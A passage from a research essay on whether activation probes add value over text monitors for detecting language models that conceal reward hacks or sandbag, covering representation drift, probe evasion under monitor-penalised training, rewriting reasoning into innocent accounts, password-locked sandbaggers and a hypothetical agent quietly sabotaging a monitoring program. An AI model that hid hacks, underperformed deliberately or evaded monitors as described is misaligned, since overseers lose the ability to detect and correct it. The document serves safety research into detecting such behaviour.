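Part of the mismatch may exist before any training against a monitor. Examples of concealed hacks are scarce, so researchers often train probes on other models' outputs or on responses written to a template. This does not necessarily make the probes much worse. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, which tracks a probe's score token by token through a model's reasoning, reports that template-based training data comes close to matching a more dynamic alternative.

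Wong and colleagues' probes did perform much worse when the domain changed. For their programming environment, they trained one probe on general datasets of deception, sycophancy and sandbagging, and another on hacks from that environment. The general probe had an AUC of 0.84 on the programming problems, compared with 0.98 for the specialised one. Similar general probes had AUCs of 0.65 for sycophantic medical advice and 0.68 for invented biographical facts.

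The false-positive rate carried over even less well. A threshold set for 10% false positives produced 40% on the programming problems. A threshold set for 1% kept false positives below 1% but caught only 13% of the hacks. Researchers comparing a probe with a text monitor at a fixed false-positive rate therefore have to set the threshold on honest runs from the testbed.

Training changes a model's weights, so the same text can produce different activations afterwards. This change in activations, called **representation drift**, can make a probe trained earlier inaccurate. Wong and colleagues measure it by running the same responses through the original and trained models and taking the difference between the probe's scores on the two.

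Let s₀ be the probe's average score on hacks when it uses the original model's activations, and s₁ its average score when it uses the trained model's. The total change in score is

s₁(new hacks) − s₀(old hacks) = [s₀(new hacks) − s₀(old hacks)] + [s₁(new hacks) − s₀(new hacks)].

The first bracket is the effect of the change in the model's text, and the second is drift. Suppose the original model's hacks score 0.9, and the trained model's hacks score 0.7 when run through the original model and 0.4 when run through the trained model. The change in text then accounts for 0.2 of the fall, and drift for 0.3.

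Researchers also need to measure drift on honest runs. If honest scores also fell by 0.3, the probe would still rank hacks above honest work as well as before, so its AUC would not change. Its recall at the old threshold could still fall sharply, but a new threshold would restore it. If only the hacks' scores fell, a lower threshold would still help as long as those scores stayed above the honest ones. If the two ranges overlapped, no threshold could separate them completely.

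Researchers disagree about what causes a model's activations to drift so that a probe no longer detects its deception. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) studied training with a deception probe in a coding environment where models learned to hard-code the expected test results. It distinguishes models that stay honest from two kinds that continue to deceive. The first kind writes deceptive text, but its activations have drifted and no longer trigger the probe. The second kind writes deceptive text that the probe scores as harmless, typically because the text includes a justification for the hack. Activations drifted whether or not the reward included a penalty from the probe, and the penalty encouraged only the change in the text.

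The paper argues on theoretical grounds that policy-gradient methods, the usual family of reinforcement learning methods for language models, should have this effect. One can see why by asking how a change in the weights can raise the average reward. If π(y) is the probability that the model writes a text y, and R(y) is the reward, including any penalty from the probe, then

∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R(y)].

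The first term makes well-rewarded text more likely. The second describes how the reward would change if the weights changed the activations, and therefore the penalty, but not the text. Policy-gradient methods use only the first term, so the update does not directly reward activations that avoid the probe, though it can still change activations as a side effect of changing what the model writes.

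Wong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an ordinary penalty is enough to teach a model to shift its activations. In their runs with probe penalties, the model first found text that the probe scored incorrectly, and its activations shifted only after hacking had become common. The average drift was −0.24 with the general probe. With the specialised probe, it was −0.32 on new training runs but zero when they repeated the runs that had supplied the probe's training data. Across their experiments, scores tended to drift further down when the penalty made up more of the reward, but the correlation was weak (−0.24).

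Their most informative result for this dispute comes from runs in which they discarded flagged responses instead of penalising them. Some of these models still learned to hack, but their activations did not drift away from the probe. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that drift is just a by-product of learning to hack. However, all the models were versions of Qwen3-4B and answered without a chain of thought.

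The dispute matters less when the penalty comes from a reasoning monitor. The monitor never sees the activations, so training does not directly reward evading a probe. But if drift also occurs without a probe penalty, as *The Obfuscation Atlas* found, a probe trained before the drift could still fail on these models. Its failure would then be weak evidence that the activations no longer distinguish hacks from honest work.

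### Frozen and refitted probes

To separate these possibilities, researchers can compare a frozen probe, which keeps the weights it learned before the training, with a refitted probe, which learns new weights from the trained model's activations. They can also apply the frozen probe to the original model's activations as that model processes the trained model's transcripts.

| Probe | Whose activations it uses | What its score measures |
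|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The trained model's | Whether a probe built beforehand still works |
| Frozen | The original model's, while reading the new transcript | Whether the new text still triggers the old probe |
| Refitted | The trained model's | Whether a new probe can separate hacks from honest runs |

Suppose the three AUCs are 0.60, 0.88 and 0.95. The first shows that the old probe no longer works on the trained model. The second shows that the text still contains much of what the probe used to detect, so drift is the main problem. The third shows that a refitted probe can still separate the two groups using the activations. If the AUCs were instead 0.60, 0.60 and 0.95, the old probe would be failing mainly because the text had changed.

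Drift cannot affect the result if a frozen copy of the original model reads the text and the probe uses that copy's activations. Wong and colleagues point out that many earlier studies of probes in training used a frozen copy, whereas their own study used the activations of the model as it changed. A frozen copy only processes text that another model wrote, so, like the separate reader in *A False Average*, it cannot detect anything that is present only in the trained model's activations. This makes it a poor choice for testing whether the trained model represents hacks that its text conceals.

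Refitting addresses that question more directly, but it reintroduces every confounder. The new probe learns from the testbed's labels, so it can learn to recognise success, length or telling phrases in the trained model's runs, or even the model itself if the honest runs come from an earlier checkpoint. A frozen probe cannot have learned features that appeared only during the later training. If it still detects the hacks at an acceptable false-positive rate, that is stronger evidence than an equally high score from a refitted probe.

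If a refitted linear probe fails, the activations may still contain the information. A linear probe separates activations with a single flat boundary, and hacks may lie on both sides of it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes. Researchers can try a more flexible probe, but the survey also cautions that how much a given accuracy shows depends on the complexity of the probe. With only a few hundred hacks to train on, a flexible probe may also overfit to peculiarities of the training runs.

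Refitting also requires independent labels for concealed hacks, which a developer may not have. A testbed comes with hundreds of them, but a developer who had such labels for a deployed model would already know about the misbehaviour, at least on those tasks. The frozen probe's score is therefore closer to what a developer could expect in practice, and the refitted probe's score is closer to an upper limit for probes of that type.

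Fitting a probe on one training run and testing it on another gives an intermediate estimate, because features peculiar to one run's hacks don't help the probe on another run. Runs can differ more than their set-up suggests. When Wong and colleagues used their specialised probe as a penalty, the activations drifted away from the probe on new runs but not on repeats of the runs that had supplied the probe's data, even though the new runs differed mainly in the order of the training problems.

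## How should the contribution of activations be measured?

A probe can pass all of these checks and still contribute nothing, because a text-only detector may already catch the same episodes. The probe's contribution is the misbehaviour that a developer would catch only by using the activations.

### Added value

Let D_text(α) be the share of misbehaving episodes that the best text-only detector catches at a false-positive rate of α. Let D_both(α) be the share that the best detector using text and activations catches at the same rate. The **added value** of the activations is

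A(α) = D_both(α) − D_text(α).

Suppose the coding agent deletes a test in 100 of 1,000 episodes, and a probe catches 80 of the deletions. A weak text reader catches 60, including 58 that the probe also catches. A developer who investigates every episode that either detector flags will find 80 + 60 − 58 = 82 deletions. If a better text reader catches 78, including 76 that the probe also catches, the total is still 82.

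| Text reader | Reader catches | Probe catches | Both catch | Either catches | Gain from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 80 | 58 | 82 | 22 |
| Better | 78 | 80 | 76 | 82 | 4 |

The probe is the same in both rows, but its gain falls from 22 to 4 because the reader improved. If a researcher had tried only the weak reader, most of the measured gain would have come from that reader's weakness.

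Comparing the two detectors' separate scores can instead understate the probe's contribution. If a reader catches 78 deletions and a probe catches only 30, the probe still adds 15 detections when the reader misses 15 of those 30.

Small gains also need many episodes. With 100 deletions, a gain of 4 has a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 10.

### Two detectors raise more false alarms than one

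The gains in the table ignore false positives on the 900 honest episodes, so they do not yet measure added value. Suppose each detector flags 5% of these episodes, or 45. The combination's false-positive rate is then 5% if both flag the same 45, almost 10% (1 − 0.95²) if their errors are independent, and 10% if they flag entirely different episodes. If allowed that many false positives, the better reader might have caught 82 deletions without the probe.

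A fair comparison therefore requires tightening the thresholds until the combination's false positive rate is back at 5%. If the detectors' errors are independent and they are equally strict, each would have to run at about 2.5%, and both would catch fewer deletions. If together they caught 77, the combination would do worse than the better detector alone, which caught 78 at 5%.

Researchers can usually do better by combining the two scores, with weights they fit on separate runs, and setting one threshold on the result. In principle, the best such combination is never worse than the text alone, because it can give the activations a weight of zero. But a fitted combination can be worse on new episodes, as happened when Jiang and colleagues added activations to code features for their Llama agent.

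The intended false-positive rate may also differ from the real one. *A False Average* set each monitor's threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores on honest runs, which should flag about 5% of them. But the monitors score in coarse steps, so many honest runs tie at the threshold, and the main monitor flagged 8.4%. For one of three agents in a later experiment, the rate was 26%. Two detectors with a nominal rate of 5% can therefore have very different real rates. Researchers can correct this by flagging only a random share of the tied runs, and they should measure the resulting rate on honest runs they did not use to set the threshold.

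### What "only in the activations" can mean

Since a model's weights and the full text determine its activations, a rule of information theory called the data processing inequality applies to them. If X is the full text, t(X) the activations and Y the label, then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is Shannon's mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Given the full text, the activations contain no further information about whether the agent deleted the test. By this measure their added value is always zero.

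Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. These contain as much Shannon information about an opponent's plans as the decrypted ones, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from them.

Their alternative restricts the reader to a family V of prediction methods, such as all linear classifiers. Each method assigns a probability to the true label and pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average penalty that any method in V achieves after seeing X, and H_V(Y) the lowest without seeing it. The usable information is

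I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible method, this equals Shannon's measure. If V is smaller, computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message does this, and a language model can too when it turns tokens into activations.

Suppose the coding agent runs an encoded command that deletes the test. The log contains the command, but a reader must decode it to learn much about what happened. If the model represents the command's effect while writing it, a linear probe might easily detect the deletion without a separate decoding step. A text reader with a decoding tool would also detect it.

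"Only in the activations" can therefore mean only that text readers of limited ability can't extract the information. Anyone making such a claim has to specify the readers, and a better reader may later overturn it. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) flagged conversations in which an error could seriously harm the user, with an average AUC above 0.91 on real-world data. Medium-sized language model monitors did about as well but used far more compute. The paper leaves open whether some dangerous states are detectable only from the internals, a question with no definite answer until someone specifies the text readers.

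The argument also assumes that the text reader sees everything the model saw and wrote. Anwar and colleagues compare an ideal reader of the prompt X and the reasoning Z with one that also sees the activations L. The second reader's accuracy exceeds the first's by at most

√(2 I(Y; L | X, Z)).

If L covers only the tokens of the prompt and the reasoning, those tokens determine L, and the bound is zero. If L also covers the answer, the bound can be positive, but the activations reflect an answer that the reader of the reasoning never saw, so part of the apparent gain from activations would come from seeing more of the text.

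*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) used usable information to measure something very close to added value, though for grammar rather than misbehaviour. Researchers had often scored a probe on a model's activations and subtracted the score of a probe on a simpler baseline, such as the identity of each word. This penalises the activations for lacking information the baseline already supplies. For example, activations that encoded the part of speech only for ambiguous words would supply exactly what the baseline lacks, but would still score below it because most words are not ambiguous.

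Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline B and another on B together with the activations, and report

Perf(B, activations) − Perf(B),

where Perf is a probe's performance on new data. The change can alter the conclusion. In ELMo, an older language model, simple subtraction showed part-of-speech information falling from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between two layers. Conditional probing showed a fall from 0.22 to 0.20, half as large.

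To apply this to a testbed, researchers would use the text detector's score, or the features behind it, as B. They should still report A(α) separately, because usable information is an average over all episodes, and a probe can raise it just by being more confident about deletions that the text detector already catches.

### Gains that researchers have measured

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), apply the same idea to deception probes. They compare a monitor that has access to a probe's output at each token with one that does not, and call the difference in performance the black-to-white performance boost. For existing probes, they found boosts that were "weak but encouraging".

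Their design compares text plus activations with text alone, which is the right comparison for added value. But the boost depends on the monitor they start from. It overstates added value if a stronger text monitor would have caught the same deceptions, and understates it if the monitor makes poor use of the probe's output. Fitting a simple statistical combination of the monitor's verdict and the probe's scores would help check for the second problem.

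*A False Average* suggests that the choice of text monitor matters a great deal. Replacing Qwen3-8B, the separate model that read the transcripts, with a 32-billion-parameter version raised the AUC of that model's verdicts from 0.57 to 0.69 and the AUC of the probe on its activations from 0.94 to 0.98, so the gap between the two shrank from 0.37 to 0.29.

The paper treats this gap as a black-to-white boost and leaves its interpretation open. However, a probe on a separate reader is in effect a text-only detector, so text-only detectors can do much better than the verdicts' AUC of 0.69. To measure what a misbehaving model's own activations add, researchers should therefore include such a probe among their text-only detectors. Against a baseline AUC of 0.98, the model's own activations could add at most 0.02.

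### Averages that hide a weak subgroup

Even a well-measured added value can mislead if it averages over very different cases. The main experiment in *A False Average* demonstrates this for reasoning monitors, using 1,095 hacks from Terminal Wrench, a dataset of command-line coding tasks. The actions alone reveal about 77% of the hacks. The researchers call the other 23% reasoning-dependent, because a monitor given the whole transcript caught them and a monitor given only the actions missed them.

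The researchers had another model replace the agent's reasoning with an innocent account but left every action unchanged. The table shows how many hacks a monitor from a different model family caught.

| Hacks | Original reasoning | Innocent account |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample (150) | 98% | 73% |
| Reasoning-dependent (209) | 96% | 4% |

The second row shows that the monitor had almost stopped working on the cases where someone needs to read the reasoning. A developer who saw only the first row would conclude that it had become somewhat worse. The cases in the second row make up 23% of the total, so a 92-point fall in them lowers the overall average by 21 points, close to the observed fall of 25.

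Added value is also an average over easy and difficult cases. Suppose 77 of 100 deletions are obvious from the log and 23 are not. A text reader catches 76 of the obvious ones and 1 of the others. With activations, it still catches 76 of the obvious ones but now catches 13 of the others. The pooled added value is 12 percentage points, but among the 23 difficult cases it is 52. The same pooled gain could also come entirely from obvious deletions that a weak text reader had missed, with no improvement on the difficult ones.

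Researchers should therefore report added value for each subgroup, but the result depends on how they define the subgroups. If they keep only the hacks that their text reader missed, the reader's score on those hacks is zero by construction. A detector that flags 5% of episodes at random would then appear to add 5 points.

One solution is to define the difficult cases with a monitor that isn't otherwise used in the comparison. In *A False Average*, reasoning-dependent hacks made up 9.7% to 43.7% of all hacks, depending on the action monitor and its threshold, but the catch rate always fell by 82 to 94 percentage points. Another solution is to group hacks by type, using labels that don't depend on any monitor. In the same dataset, 34% of hacks that left the work undone or half done were reasoning-dependent, compared with 9% of hacks that tampered with something.

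The experiments also show that a monitor meant to judge only actions needs to be shown transcripts with the reasoning deleted, because telling it to ignore the reasoning is not enough. The researchers told one monitor to ignore the agent's account and judge only whether the commands did the job. It caught 88% of the reasoning-dependent hacks when it saw their original reasoning, but 4% when it saw the same commands with the innocent account.

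Giving only one detector extra material can distort the comparison too. When the monitor received a correct solution to the task, it caught 48% of the hacks with innocent accounts. The best monitor without a solution, which had seen two examples of such accounts, caught 20%. If a detector that uses activations also receives a reference solution or hidden test results, the text-only detector should receive them too, so that any improvement from this material isn't credited to the activations.

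### A controlled design

Researchers who find a large added value on a model trained against a monitor still don't know whether concealment caused it. The text reader might have done equally badly on the same hacks if the model had reasoned openly, or the probe might be responding to some other effect of the training. Two more models, trained from the same starting point on the same tasks, can help separate these explanations.

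| Model | What training rewards | Expected behaviour | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing | Shortcuts pay, and the monitor penalises flagged reasoning | Hacks without saying so | Added value when the reasoning gives little away |
| Open | Shortcuts pay, without a penalty | Hacks equally often and says so | Added value on the same hacks without concealment |
| Honest under pressure | Only real solutions pay, with the same penalty | Solves the tasks | Whether the penalty alone triggers the probe |

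Suppose that at a false-positive rate of 5%, the best text reader catches 90% of the open model's hacks and 35% of the concealing model's. Adding activations raises these rates to 92% and 75%. The gain is 2 points for the open model and 40 for the concealing one, so concealment accounts for the 38-point difference.

If the detector with activations flags about 5% of the honest model's episodes, the penalty alone doesn't explain the result. If it flags half, it is probably responding to how the penalty changed the model, and the 40 points are much weaker evidence.

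The open and concealing models should hack equally often and in the same ways. If one mostly deletes tests and the other mostly hard-codes answers, a difference in the activations' added value could come from the type of hack. Researchers can select episodes so that both models contribute the same number of hacks of each type on each problem, if the models' hacks overlap enough.

The final test should use tasks that researchers did not use to train the probe, the text classifier or the rule that combines them. Leaving whole families of tasks out of training is also useful, because a detector may learn what a particular family's shortcuts look like.

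Measuring the contribution of activations requires several training seeds, because thousands of episodes from one training run describe only one model. In a coding task by Anwar and colleagues, hacking under monitor pressure averaged 72% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 9 points. If the contribution of activations varied as much, three seeds would give a 95% interval of about ±22 points, and ten seeds about ±6. Three seeds would then be enough to show that a gain of 40 points is real, but not a gain of 10.

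Researchers should choose the probe's weights, layers and rule for combining tokens, as well as the text reader's model and prompt, before they look at the test episodes. Otherwise they could try 20 probes and one prompt, report the best probe, and mistake the benefit of extra attempts for a contribution from the activations. They should set the thresholds using separate honest episodes from each model.

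It also helps to declare in advance what result would count as success. *A False Average* preregistered a 30-point fall in its first monitor's pooled catch rate as the criterion for a successful attack. The rate fell 22 points, and the paper reported that this missed the criterion. Without that commitment, readers could not tell whether the researchers had turned to the subgroup only because the pooled result disappointed them. Researchers who measure added value could likewise preregister their subgroups and the smallest gain they would consider useful.

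### Could mutual-information training supply the open model?

The open model is the hardest of the three to obtain. Yan and Hewitt found that some models stop describing their hacks even without a monitor in training. Anwar and colleagues propose a training objective that makes a model's reasoning more informative about its output, and their method might produce a model that hacks and says so.

The objective rewards the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the prompt. To estimate it, they sample 16 attempts at each problem. For an attempt with reasoning z and output o, the estimate is

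log π(o | z, x) − log [the average of π(o | z′, x) over the reasoning z′ of all 16 attempts],

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the output and x is the prompt. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across the 16, the estimate is log 4. If the model would have written the same output whatever it had reasoned, the estimate is zero. The method needs no labels of misbehaviour. In practice, Anwar and colleagues also divide by the length of the output and cap the reward.

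They tested the objective on three tasks with 7-billion-parameter models. In the coding task, the reward depended on two visible tests, and a solution counted as a hack if it passed both but failed a third, hidden test. The maths task accepted any negative answer. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for formal proofs, and earned the reward for anything that compiled. The last column of the table is calculated from their hacking rates.

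| Task | Reward | Hacking rate | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy if the monitor never flagged anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task only | 96% | 92% | 4% |
| Coding | Task and monitor | 72% | 28% | 28% |
| Coding | Task, monitor and mutual information | 12% | 89% | 88% |
| Maths | Task only | 99% | 32% | 1% |
| Maths | Task and monitor | 97% | 6% | 3% |
| Maths | Task, monitor and mutual information | 1% | 94% | 99% |
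| Lean | Task only | 85% | 16% | 15% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Lean | Task, monitor and mutual information | 26% | 51% | 74% |

The objective greatly reduces hacking, which is good for safety but makes the resulting model unsuitable as the open control. A plausible reason for the reduction is that solving the task honestly satisfies both the monitor, which penalises reasoning that reveals a hack, and the objective, which rewards reasoning that predicts the output.

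The monitor's high accuracy doesn't show that the model states its remaining hacks openly either. The monitor was right 89% of the time on the coding task, but the model hacked so rarely that a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right 88% of the time. A testbed would need f, the share of hacks that the monitor flags.

Anwar and colleagues also tried to restore informative reasoning in models that had already learned to conceal their hacks. They dropped the rewards for passing tests and satisfying the monitor, kept the mutual-information reward, and added a penalty for changing the outputs. The design requires a model to keep hacking while its reasoning becomes informative again, but this training also reduced hacking, from about 95% to 12% in one model and from 80% to 16% in another. The penalty didn't prevent this because it only discouraged changes in what the model writes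 after a given piece of reasoning. Once the reasoning changed, the model could follow it with honest code. Anwar and colleagues suggest that these models had mostly learned to hack after uninformative reasoning.

The same happened with a customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects and to keep this out of its reasoning. It falsely denied defects in 76% of relevant cases before the extra training and in none afterwards.

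The coding model trained on the task reward alone, which is already in the table, is a better candidate for the open model. It hacked in 96% of episodes, and the monitor's 92% accuracy implies that the monitor caught at least about nine in ten of those hacks. Anwar and colleagues trained the concealing model from the same starting point and on the same problems, adding only the monitor's reward. The two models hacked at different rates, so researchers would have to match episodes. The corresponding maths and Lean models wouldn't work as open models, because the monitor failed on them even without a penalty in training.

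For those tasks, researchers could try the mutual-information reward without the monitor's penalty, so that stating a hack doesn't lower the model's reward. Anwar and colleagues did this on the coding task with a 3-billion-parameter model, and the monitor generally missed fewer hacks but raised more false alarms. Such a model would qualify only if it still hacked about as often as the concealing one and people could read its reasoning. Readability would need checking because the mutual-information estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so it can reward a private code as much as plain language. In one run on simple equations, the reasoning became informative to the model but not to the monitor.

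Models trained with both the monitor and the mutual-information reward come closer to the honest control. The maths model faced the same penalty as the concealing model and hacked only 1% of the time. But the mutual-information reward changes the model too, and a probe might respond to that change. A model rewarded only for real solutions, under the same monitor penalty, would be a cleaner control.

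A probe's scores could also shift on any of these models for reasons unrelated to misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues had this problem when they used probes to check whether a model trained for mutual information recognised tests more often or only mentioned them more often. They could not distinguish a change in what the model represented from a change in how the probe's scores were calibrated on its activations.

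## Do results on these models carry over to models that conceal for other reasons?

Developers mainly need probes to detect a model that conceals misbehaviour for its own ends. Such a model would pursue an aim its developer rejects, and would keep the evidence out of its chain of thought because it expects someone to read it. Developers need probes less for models trained against a monitor, because they can stop training models that way. Researchers have few if any confirmed examples of models that conceal for their own ends, so they have to infer that probes will work on them from evidence that probes work on models trained against a monitor.

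### What the inference assumes

Suppose a future coding agent is repairing a program that monitors other agents. The agent prefers weaker monitoring, so it leaves a subtle fault in the program, discusses only ordinary debugging in its chain of thought, and reports that the repair is complete. Would a probe that detected when a testbed model silently deleted tests also detect this sabotage?

A probe trained on the testbed's agent, which deletes tests, could detect sabotage by another agent only if the two represented their misbehaviour in similar ways. The probe might respond to the removal of a file, to wording that tends to precede it, or to a decision to do something other than what the user asked. Of these, only the decision is also part of sabotage. If the testbed's agent deletes tests out of habit, it may never make such a decision, and the probe would then have no examples of one to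 learn from.

The sabotage would also have to be about as easy to detect as deleting a test, which is a distinct event done with one command. The sabotage might be a single wrong comparison in hundreds of lines of code, a mistake that honest programmers also make. If the honest runs in the testbed contain few such mistakes, the false-positive rate measured on them will be lower than the rate in real repair work.

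Finally, neither training nor selection should have favoured activations that the probe misses. Training against a reasoning monitor roughly meets this condition, because the monitor never sees the activations. But developers who use probes to choose between models introduce such selection, which the testbeds lack. Suppose half of a developer's candidate models conceal misbehaviour, and a probe flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. If the developer discards every flagged candidate, only about 10% of the remaining models conceal misbehaviour, down from half. But the probe has missed every one of them, so the developer cannot infer from its 90% recall how well it would work on them.

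### How closely the training resembles real training

Unlike frontier models, the models used by Mitrani and colleagues and by Anwar and colleagues have at most 8 billion parameters and learned to hack on a few narrow tasks. Narrow tasks provide few kinds of misbehaviour for training a probe, and small models may be less able to plan.

Developers also think this kind of training should be avoided. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes preserving the monitorability of the chain of thought as a core goal of the company's research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.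 If developers succeed in avoiding training against monitors, models trained that way are examples of a problem that developers won't have.

AI developers haven't always kept the chain of thought hidden from the reward function. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the language models that graded some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models could see the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

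A grader that can see the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalise it. Redwood Research reports that in OpenAI's case, access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI that the training probably did little damage, but it describes how a narrow effect could have escaped both checks. For example, a model might mention a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the attempts this grader scores. If the grader marked down only those attempts, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning and the monitorability measure stayed the same. Redwood puts the probability that the training suppressed concerning statements in this way at roughly 3%.

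In the testbeds, a strong penalty on a small model removes nearly every mention of a frequent hack. A weak influence spread over a very large training run might instead remove one rare kind of remark from a model that otherwise reasons openly. A probe's success at detecting frequent hacks is weak evidence that it would detect the rare state behind that remark.

But reasoning can also become less informative even when nobody grades it. Yan and Hewitt's models, trained without a monitor, did not mention most of their hacks, and penalising only a model's summary can also remove the penalised content from its reasoning. Redwood Research adds that developers train some models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on uninformative reasoning. It considers it very plausible that such routes matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. OpenAI had earlier found its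 models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. However, the evidence that Astra can evade monitors came largely from tests that instructed it to.

So the testbeds imitate a realistic outcome, even if developers never intend to train a model that way. This resolves only part of the doubt, because probes read activations, and two models that write equally clean reasoning for different reasons can have different activations. Researchers therefore need to know how probes perform when the concealment has another source.

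### Sandbagging on instruction

The simplest way to get a model to hide something is to instruct it to. In 2025, Bloom and Cooney introduced research updates from UK AISI on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The researchers first instructed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to imitate a much weaker model on a range of mostly multiple-choice tests. They had an independent label for sandbagging because they counted a response only if the model answered the question correctly without the instruction and incorrectly with it.

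They trained a linear probe on honest and dishonest role-play, using true and false statements that they supplied rather than ones the model wrote. The probe consistently performed very well. The text monitor, a language model that read the chain of thought, did worse as the questions got harder. The monitor seemed to rely on spotting wrong answers, which it could do only if it could solve the question itself.

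The comparison favoured the probe in one respect. The researchers hid the sandbagging instruction from the text monitor, which could otherwise have identified every sandbagging transcript from the instruction alone. But the model had read the instruction, so its activations at later tokens could still carry information about it. A researcher commenting on the update argued that this makes it very hard to tell whether a probe detects thinking about sandbagging or just the presence of instructions to sandbag. One of the AISI researchers replied that the probe probably captured something like lying or wrongness, but conceded that they lacked strong evidence for this.

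Researchers could avoid the problem by telling the model to underperform only on certain topics, so that every transcript contains the instruction but only some contain deliberate mistakes. They could then show the instruction to the text monitor as well.

The next experiment gave a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, a harder task. The model had to use programming tools to find hidden strings, called flags, in a computer environment. It succeeded 46% of the time normally and 26% of the time when told to perform badly. The text monitor had an AUC of 0.74, while the probe reached 0.97 or 0.99 depending on how the researchers combined its token scores.

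Those AUCs are high, but the researchers were surprised by how much both methods had deteriorated. An agent that can't find a flag will often guess, and an honest guess can look like a deliberate failure. With its threshold set on ordinary chat conversations, the probe caught 88% of the sandbagging transcripts and misclassified 2% of the honest ones. The result was sensitive to how the threshold was chosen and rests on only 17 sandbagging transcripts. If the probe caught 15 of the 17, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 64% to 99%.

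The same method also produced a less effective probe for the larger model on simple multiple-choice questions, where that model sandbagged at least as much as the smaller one, so the harder task wasn't the only cause. The researchers suggest that related features may overlap less in larger models, which would require training data that specifies the intended feature more precisely. This is a direct reason to doubt that good results on testbeds built on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters will hold at frontier scale.

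The researchers then fine-tuned four models to sandbag, rather than prompting them to, and trained new probes on each. At a strict threshold the probes caught much less of the sandbagging, though how much less varied between models. The researchers said they ran this experiment because they had no detailed theory of why success at detecting prompted sandbagging should be evidence of success at detecting any other kind. That reason applies equally to models trained against monitors.

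The researchers also looked for natural cases of sandbagging for comparison. A monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4 read 2,700 agent transcripts from AISI's tests between January and March 2025 and flagged 12 as possible sandbagging. The researchers read those 12 and judged them all to be false alarms. The monitor had caught 84% of the sandbagging in transcripts they had fabricated, so overt sandbagging was probably rare in AISI's tests. But the fabricated cases included notes about the strategy, so the search is much weaker evidence about sandbagging that a model doesn't write about.

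### Sandbagging that the text doesn't give away

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, designed a harder test. A red team built five models, and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two were sandbaggers, which the red team had trained from Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the smaller Llama-3.1-8B unless the prompt contained a password.

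The password supplies the independent label. A model counted as a sandbagger only if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given the password, which could not help with the task in any other way. Because the sandbaggers imitate a weaker model, their mistakes look genuine. One sandbagger, Cedar, had to count the musical instruments in a list. With the password, it correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar worked through the list and arrived at 8, much as the weaker model does when it gets such questions wrong.

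Sandbagging of this kind produces only a wrong answer, with no other trace such as the missing file left when a model deletes a test. The game is therefore closer than the hacking testbeds to misbehaviour that shows in neither the reasoning nor the actions.

The three benign models were meant to cause false alarms. One was a copy of the weak model with extra layers that only made it look larger. Another occasionally switched languages while reasoning, and the third overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. The second sandbagger, Oak, shared those last two habits and sandbagged only on the flag-finding task.

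In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the probability that each benign model was sandbagging above 90%, and said it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase, it could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

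The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers across many tests, and Taylor and colleagues think that relying on them would have led to somewhat better predictions, so this result doesn't mean that the probes were right about only one model in five. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, partly because they also flagged the benign habits. The study had only one blue team and ten models across this game and an earlier trial, which is too few to give a meaningful error rate for any method.

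The false alarms are relevant to the premise that nothing pushes activations away from the probe. The premise held, because the rules forbade the red team to train models against activation-based detectors. But the red team had seen deception probes fire on double negatives in other models, and it deliberately trained in the habit of using them. An adversary who knows roughly what triggers a probe can therefore make it less useful without access to its scores during training. A malicious developer could have that knowledge, though a model that conceals for its own ends might not.

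Taylor and colleagues say their sandbaggers may be unusually hard to catch because the red team trained the behaviour in directly. Such a model doesn't have to work out when or how to underperform, so it has no reasoning for a monitor to read, and it may have no robust concept of itself as sandbagging for a probe to detect. They say a real sandbagger that reasons about its strategy could be easier to detect, but could also be harder if it adapts to resist attempts to draw out its abilities. UK AISI's summary of the study, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, mentions only the possibility that real sandbaggers could be easier to detect.

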